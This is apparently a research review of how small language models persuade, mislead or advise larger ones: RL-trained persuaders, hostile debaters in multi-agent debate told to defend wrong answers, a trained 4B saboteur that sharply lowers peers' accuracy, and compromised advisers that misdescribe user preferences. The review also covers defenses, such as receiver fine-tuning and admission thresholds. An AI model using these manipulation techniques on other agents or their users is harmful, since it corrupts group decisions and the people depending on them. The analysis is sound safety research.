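A single reward at the end of a long conversation is hard to learn from. If every attempt in a GRPO group earns the same final reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, found that this happened in 21% of groups when they rewarded only the end of the conversation. To fix this, they measured after every turn whether the receiver was becoming more persuaded.

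The persuader was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The receiver, a frozen Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, played a character with a hidden reason to resist. One character was a hospital's head of critical care, whose colleague wanted him to give up a sepsis protocol he had helped pioneer.

After each of the receiver's replies, the software made a copy of the conversation and added a yes/no question. There were three such questions: whether the persuader understood the character's worries, whether it was being persuasive, and whether the character was now more open to the proposal. The software read the probabilities that the receiver gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, then threw the copy away, so the persuader never saw the questions. With $B_t$ as the average of $p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$ over the three questions after turn $t$, the reward for the turn is

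$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

In one conversation, the persuader played a lab manager who wanted a senior scientist to replicate a result before publishing it. When the persuader proposed a concrete 30-day plan, the three scores went from −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96 to 0.99, −0.64 and 1.00. The average rose from −0.98 to 0.45, and the persuader earned a reward of about 0.72 for that turn.

Liu and colleagues call these scores the receiver's implicit beliefs, but they are more precisely the self-reports of a model playing a role, read from its output probabilities. Only training requires access to those probabilities, so the trained persuader can work on any model that accepts text.

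The persuader received a separate reward for the final outcome, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, plus a strategy score from another model. Training on the turn-by-turn rewards alone led to full acceptance in 19.2% of 120 new scenarios. The rate was low because the persuader made characters more receptive without getting them to commit. Training on the final rewards alone raised full acceptance to 35.8%, and combining the two raised it to 52.5%. Doubling the weight on the turn-by-turn rewards lowered it to 30.0%. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model reached 5.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained persuaders, reached 25.8%.

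Liu and colleagues also tested the trained persuader on a subset of 60 scenarios with two receivers that weren't used in its training. It won full acceptance in 52% of conversations with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 it had trained on, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With only 60 conversations per receiver, each figure could be off by around 12 points. By comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna won full acceptance from a copy of itself in only 38% of conversations, and no untrained persuader got more than 28% from Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison didn't include the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, so it isn't clear how much of the 75% and 45% came from training.

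Each receiver was instructed to accept a reasonable request once the persuader had resolved every meaningful concern. GPT-5.6 Luna said yes 75% of the time while playing a character with this instruction, but it might abandon its own judgment, or an instruction from its user, much less often.

### Whether the receivers were really stronger

Most of the receivers were more capable than the models that persuaded them, but the margin varied. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 are clearly more capable. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen2.5-7B are larger relatives of 3-billion-parameter senders, and Phi-4 is also stronger than either sender. Mistral-7B may be no more capable than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which is a newer model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 sender in Liu and colleagues' experiment is a revised version released after its 14-billion-parameter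 receiver, so the two are probably closer in ability than in size. None of the receivers is among the strongest models on sale in late 2026.

### Larger models still persuade better on average

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models were generally more persuasive, although targeted training helped smaller ones a great deal. Such improvement does not necessarily make a small model more persuasive than a large one.

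The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested persuasion on people. It had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in opinion. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama to persuade raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with GPT-4o. Gaining those three points through scale alone, at that rate, would take about 80 times as much training computation.

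However, at every turn the small model produced at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model, a version of GPT-4o, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues instead fine-tuned the open models themselves on successful conversations, the gain was 0.26 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Their result is good evidence that a small model can write persuasive messages, but weaker evidence that it can learn to choose them.

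Fine-tuning worked better in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). The 835 participants read political texts, and most read texts written by a version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The version fine-tuned on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than a version that had only been trained on conspiracy websites. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. Texts by GPT-4 moved readers no more than neutral texts did, so the study is a poor guide to how model size affects persuasion.

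When models are the receivers, size within a family seems to matter less. Cheng and You found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama was barely more persuasive than the 8-billion-parameter one (0.44 against 0.42), while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were far more persuasive than either. This fits the small size effect that Laustsen and colleagues found in mixed pairs. The best large persuaders may owe their advantage mostly to how they were trained, which would explain why training a small model can close part of the gap.

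### Contested opinions and trained refusals

However, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that attackers get targets to break their safety rules far less often once the target is more capable than the attacker.

That seems hard to square with a 4-billion-parameter model that gets GPT-5.6 Luna to say yes three times out of four. Both results can be true if the receiver's reasons for resisting matter more than the gap in ability, but this is an inference that none of these experiments tested directly. Whether a scientist should delay a paper to replicate it is a contested judgment. In the experiments by Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, the receiver's opening position also came from a prompt, so the model could give it up without contradicting anything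 it had learned. By contrast, developers deliberately train models to refuse certain requests, and a more capable model is probably better at recognizing those requests.

Zhao and colleagues found that models were persuaded more often on subjective questions than on questions with a right answer. The test may explain part of the difference, because a receiver that supported or opposed a subjective claim only had to move to neutral to count as persuaded, while on the other questions it had to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters try to convince each other of false facts, such as that a writer who worked in Munich had worked in Paris. GPT-4o, the only clearly stronger model, kept the correct answer far more often than the others.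 Even the most successful persuader struggled to get above a 50% success rate.

Training could also explain the difference. Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained their persuaders on thousands of conversations, while the attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment had no comparable training. Training helps with facts as well as opinions. Ju and colleagues' three smaller models also got better at spreading false facts after training on 3,000 examples. If training accounts for most of the difference, a larger model's refusals are less secure against a specialized small agent than the capability gap suggests. Researchers could test this by having one trained persuader challenge the same larger model on an opinion, a fact and a rule in turn.

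## Debate among several models

In a debate among several models, a persuader's message reaches every other member at once, whereas in a two-model conversation it reaches only one. The members also read each other's replies, so if one adopts the persuader's answer, its reply can look like independent support to the rest. But a group also has more members who might notice if the answer is wrong.

Most experiments on groups use a procedure called *multi-agent debate*, in which the models decide on an answer as a group. They aren't assigned sides to argue, and they don't try to convince a judge, as they would in the debates that some researchers propose for supervising strong models.

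### How a debate runs

Du and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2023, and Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write it out formally. Each model first answers the question alone. In every later round $t$, model $i$ reads the question $q$ again, along with its own last response and everyone else's, and writes a new one:

$$g_i^t \sim l_i\left(q,\ g_i^{t-1},\ \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i}\right)$$

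Here $l_i$ is the model and $g_i^t$ is its response in round $t$, including its reasoning. After the last round, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Groups usually have three or four members and debate for two to four rounds.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer can't outvote two models that are right, but if the three debate first, it can create a wrong majority by persuading one of the others. Repeating the answer can make this more likely than not, even if each attempt usually fails. Suppose each of the other two has a 10% chance of switching to the wrong answer at every exchange, and neither ever switches back. The majority is then wrong with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ after one exchange and $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$ after four. Real models do switch back, and they influence each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

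Batra and colleagues found that groups made up of copies of the same model gained little from discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found the same with three other models on hard exam questions, where reasoning from peers helped no more than irrelevant text did. A member that differs from the others can have a much larger effect.

### One outsider, honest or hostile

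*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how one model affects two copies of a different model in debate, without any training. The main test used 262 hard competition mathematics problems, with four rounds of exchange and three runs of each debate. The baseline group was three copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the honest group, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced one Llama. The hostile group had the same models as the honest group, but a prompt told gpt-oss-120b to defend a plausible wrong answer.

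| Group | Llama answers changed at first exchange | Harmful share of those changes | Harmful revisions as a share of all answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llamas | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0% | 41.8% |
| Two Llamas, honest outsider | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 71.1% |
| Two Llamas, hostile outsider | 44.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

The accuracy figures cover only the Llamas. All three groups start at about 44%, but the honest group would have started at about 56% if its figure included gpt-oss-120b, which solves about 80% of these problems. An honest outsider therefore raised the Llamas' own accuracy by 27 points, and a hostile one lowered it by 22.

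The Llamas rarely changed their answers by themselves, but they did so more than three times as often with a hostile outsider. Nearly all changes were harmful in both cases (89% without the outsider and 90% with it), so harmful revisions rose from 11% of all answers to 40%. Comparing only the share of changes that were harmful would miss this increase.

### Admitting a member that might be hostile

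Suppose an operator is thinking of adding an outsider that is hostile with probability $q$. If $p_{\text{base}}$, $p_{\text{hon}}$ and $p_{\text{adv}}$ are the harmful shares for the three groups, the outsider lowers the expected share when

$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{hon}} + q\,p_{\text{adv}} < p_{\text{base}}$$

which rearranges to

$$q < \frac{p_{\text{base}} - p_{\text{hon}}}{p_{\text{adv}} - p_{\text{hon}}} = \frac{\text{bonus}}{\text{bonus} + \text{penalty}}$$

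The bonus is the improvement from an honest outsider, and the penalty is the damage from a hostile one. For the Llamas, the bonus is 53.9 points and the penalty is 0.9, so the break-even probability of hostility is 0.98. Taken literally, this means the operator should admit an outsider even if it is hostile 19 times out of 20.

Nilayam and colleagues calculate the break-even probability only for harmful revision. Applying the same formula to their accuracy figures leads to quite different advice. For the Llama models, the bonus on final accuracy is 29.3 points and the penalty is 20.0, so the break-even probability falls to 0.59.

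| Receivers and outsider | Harmful revision, first exchange | Accuracy, first exchange | Accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, gpt-oss-120b | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma 2B | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, about half of the drop from 0.98 to 0.59 comes from changing the measure, and the other half from letting the debate continue. Nearly all of the honest outsider's help comes in the first exchange, which raises the Llamas to 70%. The hostile outsider does more damage as the debate continues, lowering them to 34% after one exchange and 22% after four. It is therefore safer to let an outsider into a short debate than a long one.

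GPT-4.1's 0.96 looks reassuring, but it rests on a penalty of 0.3 points. With a penalty of 3 points it would be 0.69.

Final accuracy is the better measure for an operator who will act on the final answers. The harmful share of changes is more narrowly useful, for deciding how much to worry when a model has just changed its answer. Both versions of the formula give equal weight to losing a right answer and gaining one. Nilayam and colleagues point out that an operator who cares more about avoiding new errors than about gaining right answers should accept less risk.

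A simpler option is to skip the debate and ask the outsider directly. By itself, gpt-oss-120b is more accurate than the Llamas are after its help. A follow-up paper, *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), compared debates with a single answer from a stronger outsider in nine pairings. The debates used 41 to 87 times as many tokens, and the group's majority answer beat the single answer in only three pairings, even when the researchers picked the best round in hindsight.

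### An honest outsider in a compromised group

An outsider may help more when one of the existing members is hostile. To test this, Nilayam and colleagues told one of three Llamas to defend wrong answers, then replaced one of the two honest Llamas with an honest gpt-oss-120b. They measured the *flip rate*, which is how often at least one honest member ends up wrong on a problem that every honest member got right at the start. It was 13.6% with no hostile member, 30.8% with a hostile Llama, and 6.1% with both the hostile Llama and the honest outsider.

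Some of that improvement occurs because the swap changes which models are counted as honest members. Before the swap, they are two Llamas. Afterwards, they are one Llama and a stronger model that is less likely to abandon a right answer.

The figures still suggest that the outsider helped the remaining Llama keep its answers. If at least one of two Llamas flips on 30.8% of problems, their average flip rate must be at least 15.4%. After the swap, the remaining Llama flips on at most 6.1%, since any flip of its own would count toward that figure. Part of this drop may be because the second set includes only problems that gpt-oss-120b also got right, which are probably easier.

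GPT-4.1 showed smaller effects. On the mathematics problems, a hostile copy raised its flip rate only slightly, from 8.7% to 9.1%, and the honest outsider lowered it to 5.4%. On university science problems, the hostile copy raised the rate from 0.4% to 7.3%, and the outsider lowered it only to 2.6%.

A small model would cost less to run, but the only evidence on whether it could provide this protection is a single run in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*. The run used one honest and one hostile copy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and an honest 7-billion-parameter Qwen, on questions that the Qwen answered less accurately. The honest Gemma was 5 points more accurate than its control after the first exchange. By the last round it was 3 points less accurate, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

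### Whether a hostile member can be weaker

Except in that last run, every outsider above was at least as strong as the models it influenced. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b scores 80%, GPT-4.1 76% and the Llama 44%. In the small group, Gemma 2B scores 61% on school mathematics and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 38%. The drop to 22% therefore shows the effect of a stronger model on weaker ones.

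The hostile copies show that an adversary can succeed without being stronger than the rest of the group, but not that a weaker one could. Even an equally strong adversary sometimes fails. With GPT-4.1 on mathematics, the groups with and without a hostile copy each got 1,173 answers right, including 78 that the other group got wrong.

Nilayam and colleagues also varied the quality of the hostile copy's argument, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. The flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 10.0%, with no clear trend. GPT-4.1 flips on 8.7% of problems with no adversary, so none of the versions had much effect. The test therefore can't show which version is best, or whether small agents are held back by being worse at building derivations.

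The follow-up includes weaker adversaries. It measured each model's accuracy in a group of its own copies, then how many more right answers the receivers lost in the first exchange with a hostile outsider than they would have lost among copies. The losses below are the difference between the two published rates.

| Receiver | Hostile outsider | Outsider's advantage (points) | Extra right answers lost (points) |
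|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | Qwen 7B | −9.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | −4.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | −3.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b | +4.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | +4.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 72B | gpt-oss-120b | +14.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 1B | Gemma 2B | +23.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama 70B | gpt-oss-120b | +36.0 | 22.1 |

Weaker outsiders lowered the receivers' scores by 0.4 points on average, and stronger ones lowered them by 10.2. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that an outsider gains influence at the first exchange only if it is better at the task than the receivers.

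Llamas may simply be easy to mislead in this set-up, an explanation that fits the table about as well. All three large losses were for Llama receivers, and no Llama faced a weaker adversary. The other three receivers with stronger adversaries lost only 1.1 points on average, and Qwen 72B's score hardly changed although its adversary was nearly 15 points better. Pairing the 70-billion-parameter Llama with a weaker hostile model would help separate the two explanations.

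In one comparison that keeps the receiver fixed, Qwen 7B gave up 2.6% of its right answers when facing a hostile Gemma 12B that had been assigned a wrong answer, and 6.0% when facing the stronger gpt-oss-120b in the same role. However, Gemma stuck to its assigned answer through the whole debate in only 69% of cases, while gpt-oss-120b did so in nearly all of them, so some of the difference could be due to how reliably each model followed its instructions.

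For honest outsiders, the case that relative ability matters is stronger. Nilayam and colleagues define *reception* as the chance that a receiver with a wrong answer becomes right when the outsider is right. They found that the receivers' gain in accuracy at the first exchange was close to

$$\text{gain} \approx 1.09 \times \text{advantage} \times \text{reception}$$

with a negative advantage counted as zero. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama and gpt-oss-120b, this gives $1.09 \times 36.0 \times 0.71 \approx 27.9$ points, and the measured gain was 28.2. Part of the fit is built in, since reception and gain both depend on the same changed answers. But the formula also came fairly close on a pairing that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, predicting 15.1 points where the gain was 16.9.

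A weaker model can change many of the other models' answers with little or no gain in the group's accuracy. On 300 questions that require chaining several facts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen was 10.8 points less accurate than the 12-billion-parameter Gemmas it joined. When the honest Qwen was right and a Gemma was wrong, the Gemma switched to the right answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% when both were wrong. The Qwen also led the Gemmas to abandon right answers, and the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a gain of 1.2 points.

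When instructed to mislead, the same Qwen had little effect at first. The Gemmas lost 2.7 points more of their right answers than they would have among copies of themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. By the last round, their accuracy was 4.5 points below the control, which is probably not due to chance. A hostile copy of Gemma lowered their accuracy by 9.5 points. Qwen therefore did about half as much damage as the hostile Gemma, and needed repetition to do it. This is one run with one pair of models, but it is the most direct test here of a weak saboteur that was not trained for the task.

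### Weak members with no bad intent

A weak model might make a group perform worse just by giving wrong answers. Wynn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral-7B, which was by far the weakest of the three. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Group | Commonsense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
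|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Three Llama 8B | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama 8B, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |

Llamas lose accuracy in debate even with no weaker model present, so a weaker model's effect should be measured against a debate among copies of the same model. Compared with that baseline, adding one Mistral lowers the Llamas' accuracy by another 3 to 4 points and the GPT-4o mini pair's by 1 to 3. Each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1 to 4 points, so any single result is unreliable, but all six comparisons show a drop. Telling the models that they would score points only for correct answers didn't reduce the number of correct answers they abandoned.

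A weaker majority doesn't always make the group less accurate, however. With one GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, debate raised accuracy by 3.0 points on general knowledge and 4.4 on school mathematics, but lowered it by 1.8 on commonsense questions.

In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, gpt-oss-120b fell from 80.4% to 77.3% over four exchanges with two honest 70-billion-parameter Llamas, but stayed at about 81% without them. The Llamas rose by 27 points in the same debates, so the stronger model influenced the weaker ones far more than they influenced it.

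Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied how models in a debate behave when most of the group is wrong. The models solved puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. When Gemini 2.5 Flash began a round in a wrong majority, it ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 30.0% of the time, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, did so 3.6% of the time.

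These models were wrong at the start of the round, so the figures measure how often a model abandons a mistake it shares with others, not how well a strong model defends a right answer against weak ones. They suggest that a lone member with the right answer has a fair chance of persuading strong models but very little chance of persuading weak ones. If the strong models are responding to the quality of the argument, a small agent would probably have difficulty misleading a group of them. Puzzles like these make arguments easier to judge, because a model can check any claim against the clues. On the smallest puzzles, debate raised the average member's accuracy from 35% to 77%, a much larger gain than any in the exam-question studies.

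### Speaking order and stubbornness

In some debates, the models speak in turn, and later speakers read what earlier ones said. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped two copies of a weak model with one stronger model, using ten pairings and four sets of questions. They changed only whether the strong model spoke before or after the weak pair.

When the strong model spoke last, the group's accuracy fell, and in cases where the strong model and the two weak models had disagreed, the group adopted the strong model's original answer less often. Two weak models can thus gain influence from the speaking order, without any skill in persuasion. Xu and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by prompting the strong model to be less agreeable.

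How easily a model changes its answer can also depend on whether the models answer simultaneously or in turn. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three roughly comparable models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When two models answered simultaneously and then exchanged reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% to 3.1% of disputes, and the other two in 28% to 41%. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed strongly to what the others had said. An operator who had tested GPT-4.1 only in simultaneous debates would have greatly underestimated how easily another agent could change its verdict.

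### A small debater trained for the job

The hostile debaters described so far were guided only by a prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) strengthened one by having it draft several arguments and send the best. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a debater and compared it with several alternatives, including a rerun of that method. Their debater, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, faced three newer Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion each on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The figures below count only the answers of those three models.

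| Hostile member | Accuracy of the other three |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained 4B model | 61.0% |
| 3B persuader from Han and colleagues | 60.1% |
| 4B model using the 2024 method | 57.8% |
| 3B persuader trained to overturn right answers | 42.8% |
| Trained 4B model | 25.4% |

Training made most of the difference. The trained model reached 31.9% when it sent the first message it wrote, and the rest of the effect came from choosing among several drafts. It also worked on four sets of questions it hadn't trained on, including medical exam questions, where accuracy fell from 84.0% to 33.7%.

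Both 3-billion-parameter persuaders had learned to sway a single receiver, but only one was very effective in a group. Han and colleagues' model was trained on debatable opinions, where the receiver has no correct answer to give up. The more effective model was trained to make other models abandon correct answers. This suggests that what a persuader trains on matters more than whether it trains in a group, although the two models also differ in other ways.

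One of the three receivers had a prompt that made it suggestible, which exaggerates the result but doesn't fully explain it. If all three started at about 69% accuracy and only the suggestible one fell to 0%, the average would be about 46%. The actual average was 25.4%, so the two ordinary receivers must have averaged no more than 38%.

The receivers were larger than their attacker but still small by 2026 standards. In a separate game, Ju, Sun and colleagues had three agents try to agree on a number while a trained 4-billion-parameter model tried to prevent it. With 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agents, which the attacker had not trained against, the rate of agreement fell from 95.5% to 20.7%. With 12-billion-parameter Gemma agents, it fell only from 94.1% to 75.3%, and reinforcement learning had given the attacker no advantage. The larger receivers were easier to disrupt, but blocking an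 agreement gives an attacker less control than choosing what a group agrees on.

Ju, Sun and colleagues also trained the receivers, fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter models to prefer the answers they would have given without an attacker. Their accuracy under attack rose from 25.4% to 68.8%, and it was almost as high against the persuader that had cut the untrained receivers to 42.8%. The attacker wasn't retrained against the fine-tuned models, so one that was might do better. The training may also hurt mixed groups, since a model that has learned to keep its first answer could reject good corrections too. The Llamas' 27-point gain came entirely from accepting such corrections.

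## Small models that advise and direct larger ones

An adviser has an easier job than a hostile debater because a developer has set up the larger model to read and use the adviser's text, and both models are working toward the same result. A hostile debater has to overcome the other models' own answers.

*Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of this arrangement. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote a draft answer with its reasoning, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 revised it. When rating how unsafe a conversation was, the larger model reached at most 39.0% accuracy alone and 68.3% with the Llama's drafts. The Llama alone reached 64.3%, so the larger model was probably adopting most of its answers. On medical exam questions, where each model's best score alone was about 73%, the pair scored 75.1%.

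### The training loop

Jiao and colleagues' small model had to learn the task itself, but in Asawa and colleagues' method, Advisor Models, the small model only has to learn what to tell the larger one. Training works as it did for the book reviews. The small model writes several pieces of advice for a task, the frozen larger model attempts the task once with each, and GRPO makes the advice behind the best-scoring results more likely.

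The reward for advice depends only on the larger model's result, so bad advice earns a high reward whenever the larger model succeeds anyway. Averaging several results for each piece of advice would reduce this noise, but Asawa and colleagues found that too expensive.

In the basic two-step version, the adviser writes first and the larger model answers. In the three-step version, the larger model makes an attempt, the adviser comments on it, and the larger model revises. Commenting on an attempt is easier than advising without one, and the researchers expected it to limit the harm from poor advice. The three-step version takes two calls to the larger model for each task instead of one, although the researchers could reuse the first attempts during training. For long jobs, the adviser writes again at intervals, such as after every five actions.

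Most of the cost comes from calling the larger model. With 200 training examples, 20 passes through them and 8 pieces of advice each time, training takes

$$200 \times 20 \times 8 = 32{,}000$$

calls. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. Because they trained with cheaper models instead, their frontier results all come from receivers that the adviser had never practiced on.

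### Taxes, bugs and a rare language

They tested three tasks that call for unusual knowledge. The table shows each model's result alone and then with a trained adviser.

| Task | Test items | Model used in training | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, % correct | 25 | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8 → 76.8 | GPT-5.2: 67.2 → 85.6 |
| Software bugs, average steps | 49 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |
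| Translation from Kalamang, score out of 100 | 50 | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |

The tax result is the most striking but also the least certain. It comes from only 25 returns, all from the easiest level of the test, and the 18.4-point gain amounts to between four and five of them. A different set of 25 could easily give a much smaller gain.

The bugs all came from one Python library, and the goal was to fix them in fewer steps. A failure earned nothing, while a fix earned

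$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{40 - \text{steps}}{40}$$

so a fix in 20 steps was worth 0.75 and one in 10 steps 0.875. Before training, the adviser wrote a general four-part plan for a bug. Afterwards it gave a single search command that would find the relevant code. Gemini 3 Pro then needed 17% fewer steps and fixed as many bugs as before. The paper's abstract credits it with a 24.6% reduction, but that figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in training. Simply telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be efficient had made no measurable difference, so the adviser had learned something that an ordinary instruction did not convey.

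Kalamang is a language with very little written material, and the score measures how closely a translation matches a reference, letter by letter. The adviser helped stronger models less, adding 12.7 points to GPT-4o mini, 4.9 to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 to GPT-5. With its help, all three scored between 45 and 48. It seems to have supplied a fixed body of knowledge, most of which GPT-5 already had. The adviser also saved stronger models fewer steps when fixing bugs. GPT-5 needed only 8.1 steps per bug without help, and the adviser saved it one. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a trained adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results.

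Advice from a small model also produces much of the improvement that training the larger model would. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen adviser raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen's translation score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training the larger model directly raised it to 42.4.

### Bad advice gets through too

Before training, the tax adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. In this three-step version, GPT-4.1 mini had already made its own attempt before receiving advice, so the adviser's comments led it to replace right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

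The untrained adviser for software bugs cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. The trained adviser saved almost as many steps and brought the share back to 61.2%. The larger model was therefore already following the adviser's push for speed before the adviser was trained, and training improved the advice so that following it no longer reduced the share of bugs fixed.

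In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer receivers. They trained advisers based on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which is its maker's strongest model. Before each of the receiver's responses, the adviser could write advice or say nothing. The table gives accuracy on 320 tasks that involve using software tools over several turns.

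| Adviser | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| A copy of the receiver | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The untrained adviser's negative effect was small and may be partly chance, but the effect was also negative for both receivers on a second set of 200 tasks. After the full training, the 8-billion-parameter adviser helped each receiver more than a copy of that receiver did as adviser, so practice at advising mattered more here than general ability.

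Advice from a capable model can also lower performance. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded 91.5% of the time on customer-service tasks for a telecom company when it worked alone, but 83.6% of the time when a copy of itself gave it advice. None of the advisers had trained on these tasks.

Larger models seem to ignore advice that is clearly off topic. When Asawa and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini math, translation and code problems along with advice from a model trained on review lengths, its scores did not fall. A model can probably recognize irrelevant advice much more easily than relevant advice that is wrong, such as the harmful tax advice.

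### Advice that sets a direction

In the tax and translation tasks, the adviser supplied skill or knowledge, and the shared goal was a correct answer. GPT-5 can already write a book review of any length, so in the book-review experiment the adviser only determined the length.

Before training, the adviser gave false descriptions of users' preferences. It described Matei, who wanted ten-word reviews, as enjoying detailed ones and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it correctly described his preference for short reviews, with the same confidence. The larger model had no information in its prompt to distinguish the true description from the false one, so a compromised adviser could mislead it in the same way.

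Asawa and colleagues ran two more experiments of this kind. In one, each reader had a preferred reading level, such as elementary school or college professor. In the other, students differed in whether they wanted worked mathematics solutions to include questions and whether they wanted to see several methods. Trained advisers raised GPT-5's reward on the three preference tasks from 40% to 60% of the maximum to at least 85%. The length adviser also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reward from 0.43 to 0.84, although it had been trained with a different company's model.

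GPT-4o mini did better with the adviser than with every reader's exact preference listed in its prompt. The gap was wide when the researchers increased the number of readers from five to 100, with GPT-4o mini scoring 0.62 alone, 0.63 with the full list and 0.85 with the adviser. The adviser gives the larger model one instruction when it needs it, so the model doesn't have to find the right entry in a long list and apply it.

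The researchers told the adviser to think about length. Without that hint, it learned more slowly, reaching a reward of 0.75 instead of 0.94 after five passes through the data, but it caught up by the twentieth pass. So people training an adviser don't have to tell it the desired behavior, as long as they can score that behavior.

### Learning which advice matters

A reward for the whole task doesn't show which piece of advice helped. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's ID number when booking. After a failed booking, a reviewing model might suggest better advice for both stages. The advice about the ID would fix the error, while the advice about searching is sound but describes what the agent already does. Training the adviser on the searching advice can still improve or worsen the advice it gives elsewhere.

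Their method tries to keep only the corrections at points where advice makes a difference. It takes the larger model's recorded response $y$, which has $T$ tokens, and compares how likely that response looks with the advice and without it:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p(y_t \mid \text{with advice}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{without advice})\right]$$

If $c$ is close to zero, the response would have looked about as likely without the advice, and the method drops the correction. To set the cutoff, the method computes $c$ with advice taken from unrelated tasks. It keeps the correction only if the actual $c$ is further from zero than 95% of those values.

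Companies don't usually reveal their frontier models' internal probabilities, so the small adviser calculates $p$ itself. The value is therefore a small model's estimate about a large one, but using it to choose corrections still gave scores 2.5 to 4.9 points higher than choosing the same number of corrections at random.

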